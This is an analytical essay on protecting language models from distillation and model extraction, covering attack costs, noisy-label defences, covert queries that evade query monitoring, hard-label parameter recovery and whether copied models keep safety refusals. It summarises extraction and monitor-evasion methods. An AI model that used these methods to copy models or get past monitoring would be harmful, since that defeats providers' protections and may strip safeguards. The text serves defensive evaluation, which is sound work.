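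Some requests are much more useful for training a model than for ordinary work. Anthropic describes competitors who had Claude generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. It also describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a response it had already completed and write it out step by step. Hardly anyone outside AI development needs tasks in such numbers, so a provider can restrict such requests with little effect on other customers.

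It is unclear whether rewording a model's outputs can protect it from copying. Rewritten reasoning traces remained readable, at least to a language model, and taught passive students very little. If this still held when a competitor used a good paraphraser on the traces, it would be a counterexample to the argument. For now, there is better evidence for limiting the number of answers and hiding working that customers don't need as ways to serve customers without teaching students. *Model Privacy* (2025) treats the conflict between utility and protection as a trade-off, which is more accurate than calling it impossible to have both.

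### What the text costs

Suppose a competitor wants 800,000 responses, about as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its students of R1. Each response has 10,000 tokens, and the provider charges $25 per million output tokens:

800,000 × 10,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $200,000

Suppose a defence leaves only one response in ten worth keeping. The competitor then has to buy 8 million responses, which costs $2 million. These illustrative figures leave out the cost of the prompts, the staff and training the student, as well as any discount from a reseller or a flat-rate subscription.

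Whether $2 million would deter the competitor depends on what else it could do. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) remark in passing, about deep neural networks in general, that training one can take many months and cost millions of dollars. Gibney's article in *Nature* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for its base model.

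| Cost of developing the capability independently | Text at $200,000, as a share of that cost | Text at $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 (R1 without its base model) | 68% | 680% |
| About $6.3 million (R1 with its base model) | 3% | 32% |
| $100 million (assumed) | 0.2% | 2% |

The same tenfold defence could make copying pointless or have little effect. A company that already had DeepSeek's base model and knew its methods would save little money by copying, even without a defence. Few companies were in that position in early 2025, and the $294,000 covers computing but not the research behind the method. The second row isn't an exact comparison either, because a copier also needs a base model, though it may be able to download one for free. Anthropic says distillation takes "a fraction" of the time and cost of independent development, but gives no figure for either.

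Hiding the reasoning also raises the price of each readable token. If the customer could read only 14% of the output tokens, as in OpenAI's sample bill, a 10,000-token response would contain about 1,400 readable tokens, each costing about seven times the list price.

For a rich company, access may be a bigger obstacle than money, since collecting ten times as many responses also means opening more accounts or sending more traffic through each one.

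The yield also has to be measured after the competitor has cleaned the text. If nine responses in ten contain repeated passages that a short program can delete, the defence has not cut the yield tenfold.

### Random errors in the answers

Theoretical work on copying mostly concerns much simpler models, but it helps to identify which kinds of protection could last.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, studied a provider that deliberately returns some wrong labels. If a yes-or-no classifier gives the wrong answer with probability ρ, independently each time, the competitor can repeat each question and keep the more common answer. With ρ = 0.4, the majority of 101 answers is wrong only about 2% of the time.

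If q queries are enough to copy the classifier without the defence, with a failure probability of at most δ, then

q × [8 / (1 − 2ρ)²] × ln(q / δ)

queries are enough with it, with a failure probability of at most 2δ. The fraction is 12.5 when 10% of answers are wrong and 200 when 40% are. It grows without limit as ρ approaches one half, but by then the classifier is no better than a coin toss for customers.

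The formula gives a worst case, and better algorithms need far fewer queries. In one experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 900 queries, which would have cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices. When the provider flipped 40% of the labels, a different algorithm needed 36,546 queries, which would have cost $3.65.

The proof requires the provider to return the correct answer more often than the wrong one for every input. If a provider always gives the same wrong answer to certain questions, repeating those questions won't reveal the correct answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence whose errors depended on the input, and it defeated the algorithms that chose their own queries. Ordinary training on a fixed set of labelled examples still worked, so they suspect that a provider may have to make its model less accurate to prevent copying.

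For language models, voting works on questions with short, definite answers, but not on essays. If a teacher solves a problem 70% of the time, the most common of many answers will almost certainly be correct. If the teacher usually makes the same mistake on a harder problem, the most common answer will be that mistake. The formula also can't be used to calculate a query budget for a large language model, because nobody has derived the value of q for such a model.

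### Watching the queries

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) examines defences that try to detect copying from the distribution of a customer's queries. Karchmer wanted such a defence to let honest customers use the model freely and to catch customers who are copying the model before they succeed.

He proved that no efficient defence of this type can meet both conditions for every model that a reasonably small decision tree can compute, provided that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is as hard as cryptographers believe. The problem is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits, given many random strings and, for each one, an answer to whether the bits in those positions contain an odd number of 1s. Some of the answers are wrong. Ordinary algebra would find the positions if every answer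 were correct, but with errors the best known methods take far too long.

The proof uses covert learning, a technique that hides the copier's real questions inside queries that look innocent to any efficient observer. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) states that, as a result, a provider cannot efficiently stop such copying by analysing the query distribution alone.

Karchmer's theorem covers defences that examine queries alone, but a language model provider also sees payment cards, network addresses and the timing of requests across accounts. Nor does the theorem provide a way to disguise prompts to a chat model, which have to make sense as language if the competitor wants useful answers. Anthropic's reported 90 to 99% cut in extracted reasoning is therefore compatible with Karchmer's result. For the models it covers, the theorem does rule out a general guarantee that watching queries will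 catch every copier without obstructing honest customers.

### Recovering exact parameters from labels

Researchers long thought that labels gave too little information to recover a network's exact parameters. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that earlier papers had named label-only output as a defence. They showed that recovery was possible in principle for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. But the running time grew with 2 to the power of n², where n is the number of neurons, so recovery was practical for four neurons but impractical for 100.

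Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed this obstacle in the same year. Their attack traces the boundary between two labels, such as where a small change to an image switches its label from "dog" to "car". In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends only where a neuron switches on or off. The attack uses these bends to work out the neurons' parameters, one layer at a time. It recovered all 935,370 parameters of an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers.

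The original hard-label extraction attack was argued to take time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that this can fail in deeper networks. Some neurons are almost always on, so the attacker rarely finds inputs where they switch off, and the search can take exponentially many queries. A single such neuron can block the original attack. Ito and colleagues proposed a workaround that uses information from the next layer. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made recovery several orders of magnitude faster in tests on fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

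These attacks are still far from recovering a language model. They need inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel, but a prompt is made of whole tokens. They also rely on flat boundaries, which modern language models don't have, and on repeated inputs getting the same answer. A provider can reasonably treat exact recovery from text as a distant risk, but it shouldn't describe label-only or text-only output as a proven barrier, because one such claim has already failed for small networks.

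### Learning a language model from samples

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) comes closest to text-only copying. In its setting, the copier submits the beginning of a text and receives one random continuation without any scores.

Rank is a measure of a model's complexity. For example, a model that writes weather diaries might track only whether the current spell is wet or dry. After any opening, its probabilities for the rest of the diary are a mixture of two lists, one for wet spells and one for dry ones. Its rank is therefore at most 2, however many openings there are.

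Liu and Moitra proved that a copier can learn any low-rank model to a chosen accuracy. The number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially with the rank, the number of possible tokens, the length of the text and the accuracy required. Once it has learned the model, the copier can generate new text without querying the original. Hiding the probabilities therefore offers no fundamental protection for this class of models.

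A polynomial can still be impractically large when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and a commercial model may not have a low rank. The copier must also be able to choose any opening for the model to continue. This resembles prefill, a feature Anthropic has removed from its recent models.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a class of models that better approximates modern ones, but its algorithm requires logits. The guarantee no longer applies if a provider hides them, but this is little reassurance, because student models learn from text in practice without any such guarantee.

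There is also a theoretical case for quotas. *OML* (2024), a design for distributing models while the owner keeps control of their use, includes a proof that no such scheme is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. To resist copying, the owner must keep the number of answers below

c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error allowed in the copy, δ is the chance of failure and c is a constant. If a copier will accept twice the error, the cap falls to about a quarter. A provider can't read a safe quota from this formula, since d would be enormous for a language model. A competitor's student also starts with a great deal of knowledge, so it may need few answers, as it did in the *s1* experiment.

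### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic argues that copied models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that keep its own models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it presents no test of this claim. Whether the claim is true depends on where the safeguard operates.

Some safeguards operate outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and checks on who is using an account. The teacher's text does not contain these safeguards, so a student cannot learn them from it, and the competitor has to build its own.

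A refusal is different because it appears in the text. Gudibande and colleagues tested their 2023 imitators of ChatGPT on prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and the imitators wrote less of it than their base models had. They concluded that students could pick up some of the teacher's restraint along with its style. Yang and colleagues' students similarly picked up a habit of asking questions, even though only a fifth of the responses in their training text showed it. Copying therefore does not always remove safeguards, though avoiding offensive language is much easier than recognising a dangerous chemistry question.

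A student model can inherit from its teacher only what is in the training text, which the competitor chooses. A company that collects solutions to programming problems will see few refusals and will probably discard them as failed responses. The competitor can also replace the teacher's restrictions with its own. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from such subjects.

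Anthropic's prediction is therefore plausible for campaigns aimed at coding and tool use, but unconfirmed. A proper test would start from one base model and compare three versions: the original, one trained on the teacher's text, and one trained on similar text from another source. The tester would measure how often each helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The third version is needed to tell whether the teacher's text in particular weakened the student's safeguards or whether any further training would have done so.

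When the teacher refuses to answer, the text it supplies for training the student does not contain the answer. A copier can still acquire general programming skill from the teacher's other outputs, and perhaps use it for attacks, but does not receive the specific instructions that the teacher withheld.

### What a security claim must state

Libon and colleagues warn that a defence with no stated threat model can create a false sense of security, and that regulators and lawyers may rely on it as well as engineers. A claim that others can check needs to state:

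1. The asset and the goal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, sort ten defences by whether they inspect queries, change responses or examine finished models. They measure each against its own purpose and decline to combine the results into one score, since a watermark can work perfectly without making the student any worse.
2. The competitor's calls, prompts and interface, with a reason for each budget. Libon and colleagues recommend basing the budgets on what a competitor could afford compared with its next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch.
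3. The student, including its score before distillation and any reinforcement learning afterwards.
4. The cleaning and rewording that the tester tried before training. Liu and colleagues train a new student on each reworded set of responses, because rewording can remove a watermark and also damage the lessons in the text. They found that weakening a watermark can make the student less capable, so removing one is not always free.
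5. The student's results with and without the defence, including the margin of error.
6. The cost to customers in accuracy, price, delay and wrongly blocked requests.
7. The model version, the date and the known gaps, such as transcripts that resellers already hold. Libon and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation whenever the interface changes.

The test also needs to use about as many queries as a real attack would. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 queries for most comparisons and at most 10,000, which suits a controlled experiment but is far below the millions of exchanges in the reported campaigns.

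A provider could meet these requirements with a statement like this one, in which the numbers are invented: "On 1 December, we tested version 5 of our model against a simulated competitor that had 50,000 programming tasks, 200,000 calls and no access to reasoning traces. The competitor cleaned the text and trained its student further with reinforcement learning. The student gained 4 points (±1) on our software test, compared with 11 without the defence. The defence wrongly blocked 1 in 2,000 legitimate requests. We did not test attacks that use purchased transcripts." The claim "Our model is protected against distillation" meets none of the requirements.
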